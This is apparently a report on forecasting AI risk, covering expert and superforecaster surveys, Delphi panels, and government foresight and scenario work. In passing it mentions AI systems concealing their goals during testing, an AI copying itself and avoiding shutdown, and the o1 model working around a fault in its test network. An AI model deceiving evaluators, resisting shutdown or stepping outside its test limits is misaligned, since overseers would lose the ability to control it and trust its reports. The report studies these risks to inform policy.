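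The middle row is a closer match, since it uses the same sum of money. Both experts and superforecasters gave such an event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance by 2031 of 16 percent for the experts and 18 percent for the superforecasters. These figures cover every kind of AI disaster, with a threshold of only 50 deaths, yet they are lower than the figure Saeri and colleagues' Delphi panel gave for dangerous capabilities alone. This is probably partly because the forecasters had to imagine a single event, whereas the Delphi panellists could add up losses over five years and include harms to rights and democracy. The panellists may also have been more worried.

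The forecasters most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. In the Delphi study, infrastructure errors would mostly fall under "lack of capability or robustness", which was not among the five most severe risks. The forecasters' lower threshold for a major event probably explains the difference, since a failure in a power grid or a hospital system can easily kill 50 people but is very unlikely to kill a million.

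The experts' answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent in the slow scenario and 10 percent in the rapid one. Forecasters on both sides argued that fast progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. Someone who expects such warnings can believe that AI is dangerous and still give the worst outcomes a low probability.

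A median is also a poor measure of how far a panel agrees. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the panel's earlier surveys and attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. A minister could therefore get very different answers from two well-qualified members of the panel.

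### Why specialists and forecasters differ

The institute had earlier compared specialists with superforecasters in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament had 169 participants and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. Few participants changed their minds during the months of argument.

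Self-selection explains some of the gap. People who consider AI dangerous are more likely to study the danger professionally and to volunteer for a panel about it. Saeri and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, and add that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The two groups also tend to start from different evidence. Superforecasters usually begin with how often something similar has happened, and no technology has wiped out humanity. Specialists are more likely to begin with how a disaster might unfold, for example if a model conceals its aims during testing. Past events are a poor guide if AI is unlike earlier technologies, while a detailed story can make an unlikely chain of events feel probable.

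The superforecasters earned their record mostly on political and economic questions with answers due within a year or so, which is limited evidence of how well they can forecast a new technology over several decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that they did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is only a mild reason to distrust the superforecasters' lowest risk estimates, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people will keep it under control.

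Waiting will also do little to show which group forecast better. If humanity survives the century, the specialists' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk will earn a Brier score of 0.0018, and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent will earn about 0.00003. Both scores would be nearly perfect on a scale from 0 (best) to 2.

In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), Rosenberg and colleagues studied what would bring the two sides closer together. They recruited 22 people who were either very concerned about AI or sceptical of the risk. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI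 system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. Most of their disagreement seems to rest on broader views about how the world copes with new dangers, which a few years of news would change very little.

Superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about the most extreme outcomes. In the 2026 survey, the superforecasters thought an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was slightly more likely than the experts did. Governments may not have to decide who is right even about the extreme outcomes, because a 0.38 percent chance of losing eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a lot of precaution.

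### A policy panel on European AI rules

The policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues was much smaller and used a different kind of expert. They invited 203 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and European Union institutions, and 22, including two from industry, answered the first questionnaire in spring 2024.

Respondents chose up to three risks to democratic societies from the organisers' list. Twelve of the 22 chose the concentration of power in AI companies, ten chose disinformation, and nine chose bias and discrimination. Only five chose the safety and security of advanced AI systems. Several respondents wrote that they worried more about harm to society in the near and medium term than about threats to human existence.

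Saeri and colleagues' panel, which included many specialists in AI safety, ranked dangerous capabilities highest, so each panel's top choice partly reflects who was on it. However, both panels ranked the concentration of power near the top. Different organisers recruited the two panels in different ways, so their agreement is better evidence of wide concern among experts than either result alone. It doesn't show that the concern is correct, because both groups read much of the same research and news.

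The European panel's views on policy were more distinctive. Respondents rated money and staff for the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act as the best way to keep it up to date, above a technology-neutral definition of AI, which European lawmakers favour as a way to make laws last. Four-fifths opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation, which was fairly predictable with so few companies on the panel. The panel's makeup is less likely to explain the finding about enforcement, since businesses also want to know how regulators will apply a law.

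The word "consensus" can be misleading in these results. Ojanen and colleagues report a high consensus that governments were "neutral to unlikely" to severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons in the next few years. That 82 percent combines the 41 percent of respondents who answered "unlikely" with the 41 percent who chose the midpoint of the scale, so half of them did not say that restrictions were unlikely.

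Forced rankings also changed the panel's apparent priorities. Respondents repeatedly praised citizen participation in their comments but ranked it last in a list of priorities. Some complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer because they considered many options equally important, and the organisers dropped such questions from the second round.

### A panel on synthetic biology and AI

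In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) asked how synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and systems) might combine with AI and other technologies to produce new biological weapons. They contacted 25 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 13 agreed to take part. The panelists came from public health institutes, the military, universities and the gene-synthesis industry.

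The organisers began with open interviews in February 2024. They didn't send the questions in advance, and they let the experts focus on what they thought most relevant. They turned the answers into a survey of 131 items, so the experts could raise dangers of their own before the list was final, unlike Saeri and colleagues' panellists. Two survey rounds and two online workshops followed.

The panel picked out protein design tools, machine learning that predicts chemical reactions, and large language models as the most relevant uses of AI. The 2020 bioengineering scan had already listed protein design, so the panel confirmed a known issue there. The organisers chose not to recruit AI specialists because their focus was biosecurity. The panel's views on AI are therefore those of informed users and observers in 2024, and they provide little evidence of what newer models can do.

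When the organisers of this study of synthetic weapons asked the experts which biological threats worried them most, they ranked natural outbreaks first, with 54 points, and the deliberate release of a genetically modified pathogen last, with 31. "Concern" combines how likely a threat is with how bad it would be, and natural outbreaks are frequent. Still, eight of the 12 experts who answered thought that synthetic agents could become more relevant than conventional ones within ten years.

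They were also more worried about people than about machines. They agreed that the most important weaknesses that could let somebody make such a weapon were poor awareness of the risks, too little biosecurity training and lax control of access to high-security laboratories. They considered raising awareness the most effective remedy but couldn't agree on how to do it.

Sabra and colleagues also define agreement generously. They call a result a "weak tendential consensus" when at least 75 percent of answers fall within three neighbouring points on a scale, and most of their scales had only five points. If 12 people answered such a question at random, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least nine of them would land on any given set of three neighbouring points. The chance of finding a weak consensus is higher still, because the organisers could use whichever set held the most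 answers. Results with this label, such as the suggestion that incentives would raise awareness, are therefore barely distinguishable from no agreement.

Sabra and colleagues withheld the panel's most specific work because the details might help an attacker. The organisers wrote three scenarios of biological attacks, based on exercises in which people play the attacker, and asked the experts to judge how each weapon might be developed and released and what harm it would do. After the first workshop, the group developed a fourth scenario, involving a virus. If the experts noticed a danger that nobody had recognised before, it could well be in these unpublished results, and a later count of what panels had found would not include it.

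## How government foresight units use scans and scenarios for AI

A minister who receives a shortlist of 20 issues, or a panel's estimate that an AI risk has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, still has to decide how to respond. Many governments have foresight units to help with this, small teams of officials who work out what signals and forecasts could mean for policy.

Suppose a horizon scanner reports that a few companies now let AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, pay invoices without human review. The unit's staff look for similar cases, ask auditors and banks whether the practice is spreading, and list the policies it could affect, such as the rules on company audits. They then write scenarios in which unsupervised payments are rare, common or badly abused, and invite the officials responsible for audit rules to test their current plans against each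 one. If the work goes well, those officials leave with a decision to make and a sign to watch for, such as an insurer refusing to cover agents' mistakes.

The unit usually can't change the audit rules itself. It has to persuade a department that can.

### Units in Singapore, Canada and Britain

Singapore's government started its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme in 2004, after a terrorist plot in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003 took it by surprise. The programme's analysts work in the national security secretariat in the Prime Minister's Office and use software to gather and sort reports. A second unit, the Centre for Strategic Futures, opened in 2009 and looks further ahead. Working so close to the prime minister makes it easier to get senior officials' attention. But the scanning programme publishes little, so outsiders can't tell whether it noticed any AI risk early or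 whether anyone acted on its findings.

Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, writes much more for the public. For *Foresight on AI* (2026), its staff reviewed the literature, talked to AI experts and government analysts, and condensed 20 earlier findings into four scenarios. They present much of the material in comics and short stories. In one, a woman with good credit applies for 22 flats, is turned down every time, and never finds out why. Her landlord's AI system has recorded her brother, who looks after her son when she works nights, as a suspicious visitor and has shared this with other landlords.

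A housing official could read this in two minutes and wonder whether tenants should be able to see what landlords share about them. Policy Horizons Canada deliberately offers no specific policy guidance, so the official would have to work out the answer alone.

The Government Office for Science, which supports the British government's chief scientific adviser, publishes its scenarios and helps departments apply them. It has explained its method in enough detail for outsiders to examine the choices behind it.

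### How Britain built its AI 2030 scenarios

The office built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), staff began with five "critical uncertainties", factors that are very important to the future of AI and very hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and who can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

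For each uncertainty, the staff described two plausible extremes for 2030. Access, for example, could range from a few companies controlling the best models to almost anyone being able to use them. Two extremes for each of five uncertainties give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, far too many to write up.

To reduce the number, the staff tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of extremes, so this takes 40 judgements. If the staff decide, say, that people would never make heavy use of AI that had barely improved, they remove eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. One mistaken judgement could therefore exclude eight futures that deserved attention.

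Experts then voted on the thirteen remaining combinations, choosing the five they considered most diverse and informative, so a place in the final set doesn't mean that anyone thought a scenario likely. As in horizon scans, a drawback of voting is that a scenario only one specialist sees value in will probably lose.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty. The last column shows the closest scenario in the 2026 update.

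| Scenario from 2023 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation | Closest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Take-Off (merged) |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Transformation Economy |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Take-Off |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Slow Burn |

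The writers used the original 32 combinations as a starting point and then applied their own judgement. Many of the scores lie between the extremes, so the finished scenarios are not simply five of those combinations.

The writers had to work quickly because the Government Office for Science wanted the results to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The office acknowledges that they may have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. It also commissioned a small, hurried study of public opinion, in which participants found the risks in the scenarios easier to imagine than the benefits and prioritised safety over capability.

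The full report is dated January 2024, but the Government Office for Science did not publish it until 28 April 2025. A companion paper from October 2023, for which the office consulted more than 50 experts, had already set out some of the thinking on possible futures to 2030. Still, readers outside government got the full scenarios 15 months after they were finished, a long time in this field.

### Testing a plan against the scenarios

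The office suggests three uses for the scenarios. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there, which is called backcasting. They can also test how a policy would perform in each scenario, or check whether a plan would survive a sudden shock.

To illustrate the second use, suppose a tax office plans to replace half of its telephone advisers with AI agents by 2030. The table shows how the plan would fare in the five scenarios from the 2026 update.

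| Scenario | The world in 2030 | What happens to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI progress has slowed, and agents still need occasional human help | Too few advisers remain for difficult calls |
| Open Frontier | Freely available models are nearly as good as the best, and misuse is widespread | The service is cheap, but criminals impersonate taxpayers and hijack agents |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved | The plan works |
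| Transformation Economy | AI does most tasks without people, and many office workers lose their jobs | The agents cope, but calls about lost income rise and the office depends on a foreign supplier |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and some systems conceal their goals | Nobody can be sure the agents apply the law correctly, and few staff can take over |

The tax office might respond by cutting a quarter of the advisers first, training the rest to handle difficult calls, and insisting on a contract that lets it change supplier. This revised plan would do acceptably in most of the scenarios but waste money in Augmented Growth, where the original plan would have worked. The tax office can't tell from the scenarios whether the extra safety is worth the extra cost, because the Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each one is.

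The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. This makes policies easier to test, but officials have to remember to look for the risks those policies create, such as a tax office that can no longer answer its phones without AI.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published new scenarios produced with the AI Security Institute and the British technology ministry. According to figures it cites from the evaluator METR, the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

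The uncertainties changed much less. Staff reviewed the original five, decided that they still covered the main questions, and made small adjustments after peer review. They separated job losses from the use of AI, because a technology can spread widely without putting many people out of work. They also moved constraints such as computing power shortages under capability and renamed several headings. The sixth uncertainty created by the split doubles the number of possible combinations to 64, but the final set still has five scenarios, four of which have a clear predecessor.

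The office rewrote the evidence and the stories, and it also changed the scoring scales. In the 2026 set, a capability score of 1 means that progress has slowed but AI in 2030 is still substantially better than in 2026. Readers therefore can't directly compare scores across the two sets.

The original frame may have stayed stable because it was sound. It remained usable through almost three years of rapid change, and the organisers of a Canadian workshop, described below, built their scenarios from three similar uncertainties: how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers lead the field. This agreement is only modest support, because the two teams read some of the same research.

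But the British headings are so broad that almost nothing could have shown them to be incomplete. Adoption, for instance, can include chatbots in tax offices, children who prefer AI friends, and hospitals that can't work without a particular model. New developments will nearly always fit under one of them, just as odd finds in a scan will fit under "misuse", but they may still get little attention there.

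Policy Horizons Canada devoted one of its four scenarios to emotional relationships with AI. In one story, a newly married woman tells her wife that she has been with an AI called Ava for three years, and the three of them end up in counselling. The British scenarios instead cover dependence on AI companions under adoption, and the Government Office for Science lists loneliness among the effects policy-makers may wish to explore further. An official who used only the British scenarios could easily treat the subject as minor.

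The update also left no scenario that combined very capable AI with low use. The first set had included one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off, where most businesses use AI. The office says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, and accepts that this could be wrong if access is tightly restricted or legal and cultural barriers persist.

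That missing future matters for early warning. In that future, a few developers could have systems far more capable than anything they sell, while work in offices and schools changed little. A government that judged AI's importance by how many businesses used it would then see little cause for concern.

The frame is probably good enough for testing policies, but the fact that it has lasted is weak evidence that it covers everything important. The office could check by asking a new group to name the main uncertainties before seeing the existing list. Reviewers who start from a list tend to suggest rearranging it, and most of the changes in 2026 were rearrangements.

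### The Canadian workshop on AI and national security

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a one-day meeting in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on the meeting.

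The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 scenarios, and chose five of them before the meeting. In the mildest, AI stalls at its current level. In another, it nearly matches people at every mental task. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Several rivals control it in one scenario, a single actor controls it in another, and nobody controls it in the third.

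The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglected them. This was a reasonable way to use a single day, but it partly determined the main finding, that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 percent chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan, but the workshop provides no evidence about whether the chance is that high.

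The discussions were more useful for showing what the scenarios had left out. Participants who considered the stalled future concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security anyway. Those who considered near-human AI worried that people would forget how to do work they had automated, leaving nobody to take over when systems failed. Several people also thought that emotional attachment to AI systems deserved more attention as a security weakness. None of the organisers' three variables covers attachment or lost skills, so participants could not have identified these concerns from the grid alone.

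The group discussions also revealed participants' assumptions. The organisers split the future in which one actor controls superintelligence into an American and a Chinese version. The group discussing American control saw a danger of nuclear war and permanent domination, but also hoped for solutions to major problems. The group discussing Chinese control identified no benefits, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. Different people discussed each version, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that participants in a Canadian security workshop will examine some countries' ambitions more sceptically than others.

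In the closing session, participants asked for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measurements and planned responses when a system crossed a threshold. "We need as much warning as possible," one said. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

### Official duties to warn

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons.

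The European Commission may respond to an alert by demanding documents, evaluating the model, or requiring the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Few foresight units send their findings to a body with such powers.

Under the Act, however, the panel "may" send an alert and the Commission "may" use its powers, so neither has to act on an early sign. The requirement for a concrete risk also excludes most weak signals. For example, an expert who noticed prompt injection in September 2022 would have struggled to show a concrete risk, because the weakness affected many products at once and had not yet done serious harm.

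The Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident by the harm caused, such as a death or serious damage to property, so the reports are useful for learning about failures but come too late for an early warning.

In October 2026, the British government said it would consider how companies and public services could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through a cybersecurity bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Two government bodies are also working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could develop faster than the emergencies that governments usually plan for.

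Near-miss reports would be particularly useful to scanners. Outsiders learned how OpenAI's o1 model had worked around a fault in its test network because the company chose to publish the episode. A reporting duty could reveal similar cases that companies now keep to themselves. The October announcement did not create such a duty, and the Cabinet Office says officials still have to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to report. For now, the AI minister has asked companies to listen when their own scientists warn of serious dangers.

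### Why findings go unused

The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials read the scenarios and find them helpful in workshops, which is not true of many foresight reports. It is harder to show that the scenarios changed any policy.

Often no single team is responsible for a new risk. For example, AI agents that pay invoices without supervision would concern the officials responsible for company audits, fraud, banking and AI, and each team could reasonably expect another to take the lead. A foresight unit can therefore brief all four teams without any of them acting.

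Political terms are short as well. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029, so a minister who spends money on preparing for 2030 may be helping a successor from another party. The money comes out of this year's budget, and the minister may get no credit if it prevents a disaster.

Officials also learn to base policy on evidence, and an early signal comes with very little. If a scanner proposes new rules because of three odd incidents and a blog post, a finance ministry will ask how often the problem occurs and what it costs. By the time anyone can answer, the warning is no longer early. Officials can reduce this conflict by matching the response to the evidence. Three odd incidents are too little evidence for a new law, but they may justify a week of testing or a letter to the companies involved.

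Canada's experience shows that governments can be slow to follow up on a warning. In May 2023, the Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), a restricted intelligence assessment, warned of unexpected leaps in capability that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". The Ottawa workshop took place 22 months later, and several participants said such a varied group had never met to discuss the subject before. Officials may have done more in secret, but at least some of the people they needed to consult had not met until then.

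In 2013, Jon Day reviewed horizon scanning across the British government for the cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant. Day, who chaired the committee that oversees British intelligence assessments, took horizon scanning to mean looking beyond the parliamentary term. He found that departments did useful work separately but coordinated it poorly and often failed to connect it to decisions.

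The Day Review recommended that the Cabinet Office coordinate scanning across departments and that a group of top officials under the cabinet secretary consider the results. Departments would keep their own specialists and share what they found.

These changes address ownership most directly, since a group of senior officials can tell one department to take charge of unsupervised payments. They also help a little with short terms of office, because senior civil servants keep their posts when a government loses an election, but they do much less about the lack of evidence. Senior officials who choose the topics may also ask mainly about dangers they have already heard of, which would push the scanners towards known issues. A unit that reports to such a group therefore needs some time each year for searches that nobody has requested.

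### Reducing vulnerability when probabilities are unknown

A government can sometimes prepare for a risk without a reliable estimate of how likely it is. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) summarise a guide to this approach that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They point out that traditional risk assessment needs a probability and a severity, and that for many AI risks nobody can estimate either with confidence. For example, officials may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks but not how many more attacks an economy will suffer.

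The guide proposes reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and preserving the ability to adapt as people learn more. In the earlier example of an AI fault that stops card payments, a government could make sure shops can still take cash. It could discourage large banks from all relying on the same fraud model, and pay for enough trained staff to approve payments by hand.

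A calculation with invented numbers shows where this approach helps. Suppose a shutdown would cost £1 billion and a £30 million backup system would halve the damage. The expected saving is the probability of a shutdown multiplied by £500 million. If the chance that AI causes one is 1 percent, the backup saves £5 million and isn't worth buying, but at 20 percent it saves £100 million, well above its cost. A government that can't tell which figure is closer to the truth can't use this calculation to decide whether to buy the backup.

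Suppose that floods, power cuts and ordinary software errors would also stop payments, and that the chance of this, based on records, is 8 percent over the life of the system. The backup saves £40 million from these causes alone, so the government can buy it without settling the argument about AI.

Vulnerability reduction therefore works best when a measure is cheap or protects against several dangers. One participant in the Ottawa workshop compared such measures to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Many of the measures that Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend regardless of how AI develops fit this description, including stronger defences against cyberattacks and better detection of new diseases.

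When a measure is expensive and protects only against an AI risk, the probability of that risk matters again. Pausing the development of a new kind of model, for instance, could cost a great deal and would not protect against other hazards such as floods. There is also no obvious backup for the worst scenarios, in which people permanently lose control of AI. Preventing those scenarios means influencing what developers build, and officials would have to decide how much to restrict developers without a reliable estimate of the risk.

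In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also obstruct beneficial uses. They recommended societal adaptation as a complement to these controls.

A foresight unit that can't predict how an AI model will fail can still ask hospitals, banks and power companies which models they depend on and how long they could manage without them. These organizations can answer now, and if several hospitals name the same model, officials have evidence of a shared weakness before anything goes wrong.

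## How well scans and panels predicted earlier technologies

Acting on a warning takes time and money, so officials need to know how often earlier warnings proved right. Organisers of scans and Delphi panels have rarely checked. Those who did found that some of the issues they had flagged became important, but they usually reviewed only their own lists and so learned little about what they had missed.

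### The first conservation scan, ten years later

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) traced what became of the 15 issues in the first annual conservation scan. They wrote a short review of each issue and counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan. They also used anonymous scoring rounds, like those in the original scan, to rate how much each issue's importance had changed.

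They judged that five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged.

A 2010 survey of 12 international conservation organisations provides the best evidence that the panel was early. Of those that answered, 77 percent had not heard of the microplastics issue, 54 percent of synthetic meat, and 31 percent of mobile sensing. (The percentages fit ten, seven and four out of 13 answers, so one organisation may have answered twice.) These were the professionals who would have to deal with the issues. When researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness had risen most for microplastics and synthetic meat. Kemp and colleagues estimate that the annual scans picked up both issues about six years before the public noticed them.

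A third of the issues became important if only widespread effects count, and nearly three-quarters did if moderate effects count too. When introducing their South African scan, Seymour and colleagues mention the five issues with widespread effects and the six with moderate effects, but not the other four.

The reviewers were also grading their own work. They call the exercise "our first horizon scan", and Sutherland and Clout helped write both the scan and the review. They did admit that three issues came to nothing, but a lenient grader could easily have moved an issue from "low" to "moderate" without noticing. Article counts are less open to this bias, but they measure attention more than harm, and microplastics could get heavy news coverage without doing much damage to wildlife.

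The review also lacks a comparison group. In 2009 the panel rejected 46 of the 61 issues members submitted, and the review covers only the other 15. If a third of the rejected issues also became important, the scoring and the workshop did not improve on the members' first suggestions. Anyone with the original long list could check this fairly easily using the same article counts.

### Britain's early-warning system for medical technology

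Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new drugs, devices and tests that might have a large impact. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated its predictions like a medical test, measuring how many high-impact technologies it identified and how many others it wrongly flagged. They compared the predictions with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

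| Measure | Meaning | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of important technologies that the centre had flagged | 71% | 36 to 92% |
| Specificity | Share of unimportant technologies that it had left unflagged | 73% | 64 to 80% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged technologies that proved important | 14% | 6 to 30% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged technologies that proved unimportant | 98% | 92 to 99% |

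The counts below fit all four percentages. They are a reconstruction, worked backwards from the results.

| | Proved important | Proved unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 31 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 84 | 86 |
| Total | 7 | 115 | 122 |

If these counts are right, the centre caught five of the seven technologies that mattered and raised 31 false alarms. Flagging 36 of the 122 at random would have caught about two of the seven, so the centre's staff had some skill. But seven technologies is a very small sample for measuring skill, so the interval around the sensitivity is wide. One more miss would have lowered the sensitivity from 71 to 57 percent.

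The 98 percent is only slightly better than chance, since about 94 percent of all the technologies proved unimportant and a random selection of 86 would have had about the same share. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The centre was right about 89 of the 122 technologies, or 73 percent, but calling every technology unimportant would have been right 94 percent of the time without identifying any of the important ones.

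Simpson and colleagues considered the system's accuracy acceptable. About one alarm in seven was real, so whether that is good enough depends on how much the health service spends responding to each alarm. If an analyst spends a few days checking each flagged technology, five useful warnings justify 31 wasted checks. Training staff or buying equipment after every alarm would waste a great deal of money. As a rough rule, acting on every alarm is worthwhile only if an early warning of an important technology is worth more than seven times the cost of responding to one alarm.

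The results may make the system look somewhat more accurate than it was. Simpson and Packer, two of the evaluators, later worked at a horizon-scanning centre at the same university, so they may have had ties to the system they were judging. The evaluators acknowledge that expert opinion is an imperfect standard. They also graded predictions the centre had made, so the two misses probably don't include technologies its staff never looked at.

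### Why rare dangers produce more false alarms

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, the proportion of all candidates that turn out to matter, as well as on the skill of the scanners:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The base rate in the health test was about 6 percent. The table shows what would happen if the centre's staff judged 1,000 candidates in fields with different base rates, with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the health test.

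| Candidates that matter | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1 in 100) | 7 | 267 | 3% |
| 57 (as in the health test) | 41 | 255 | 14% |
| 200 (1 in 5) | 142 | 216 | 40% |

A minister who saw only the last column might dismiss the staff in the first row and promote those in the third, although both groups are equally good at the job. Hit rates from different scans are hard to compare for the same reason. A third of the first conservation scan's issues had widespread effects, compared with 14 percent of the British centre's alarms, but the conservation panel chose from ideas its members had already picked out as promising, so its base rate was probably higher.

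When dangers are rare, scanners mainly need to get better at rejecting unimportant candidates. If one candidate in 100 is important, they would need a specificity of about 96 percent, rather than 73, to keep one alarm in seven real. Raising sensitivity to 100 percent instead would only increase the share of real alarms from about 3 percent to 4 percent.

Checking the flagged items a second time also reduces false alarms, but it misses more of the important technologies. Suppose a new team re-examined the centre's 36 alarms with the same accuracy as the first team and made unrelated mistakes. The share of alarms that were real would roughly double, to 30 percent, but only about half of the important technologies would pass both checks. Teams that read the same evidence would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

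The health centre's scans are easier to evaluate than most because companies have to test medical products before they can sell them. An evaluator can use records of trials and applications to list the candidates and see which ones the centre didn't flag. Nobody has a list of every development that might threaten wildlife, let alone every danger that might come from a new technology. Without such a list, an evaluator can't calculate specificity or the base rate.

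### Long-range forecasts

RAND's 1964 Delphi study looked much further ahead. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a RAND article, Bauman (2020) credited the panels with foreseeing artificial organs, readily available oral contraception and automatic translation. Their population forecast was off by about 80 years, as they expected eight billion people by 2100 and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. One panellist thought armies would learn to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground, and the organisers were surprised that the other experts didn't reject the idea.

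Bauman's article discusses selected examples without giving an overall score, and it grades some predictions generously. For example, one expert had predicted that people would breed intelligent apes and whales to do menial work. Bauman compares this with armed forces training marine mammals to find mines, but adds that they were already doing so in 1964.

Several of the 1964 questions would be hard to grade. The panel on scientific breakthroughs thought there was an even chance of "reliable weather forecasts" by 1975. People could reasonably disagree about whether that came true, depending on whether they had in mind forecasts for the next day or the next week. The same panel's median date for the socially accepted use of drugs to control personality was 2050. It fell to 2000 in a later round, after Gordon and Helmer had sharpened the wording, and they could not be sure why. Antidepressants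 were common by 2000, but the revised forecast was right only if they count as controlling personality.

Japan's government has checked its forecasts far more systematically. About every five years since 1970, it has asked experts what advances in science and technology they expect over the following decades. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) reports that about 70 percent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, at least in part, by the time of the ninth. The table shows how the topics stood about 20 years after each survey.

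| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1970) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1991) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the 70 percent were partial successes. If only full successes count, the best survey scored 28 percent and the most recent scored 10 percent. The scores may have fallen steadily because the experts became less accurate, took on harder topics, or were graded more strictly. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

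Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a forecast came "partly" true. Experts in one of the Japanese surveys expected scientists to sequence all the DNA bases in human chromosomes. Researchers declared the Human Genome Project complete in 2003, but others filled the remaining gaps only about twenty years later, so a grader in 2010 could have defended any of the three verdicts. The experts also expected effective prevention of Alzheimer's disease, a permanently staffed moon base and a room-temperature superconductor in the 2010s, but none of these arrived in that decade.

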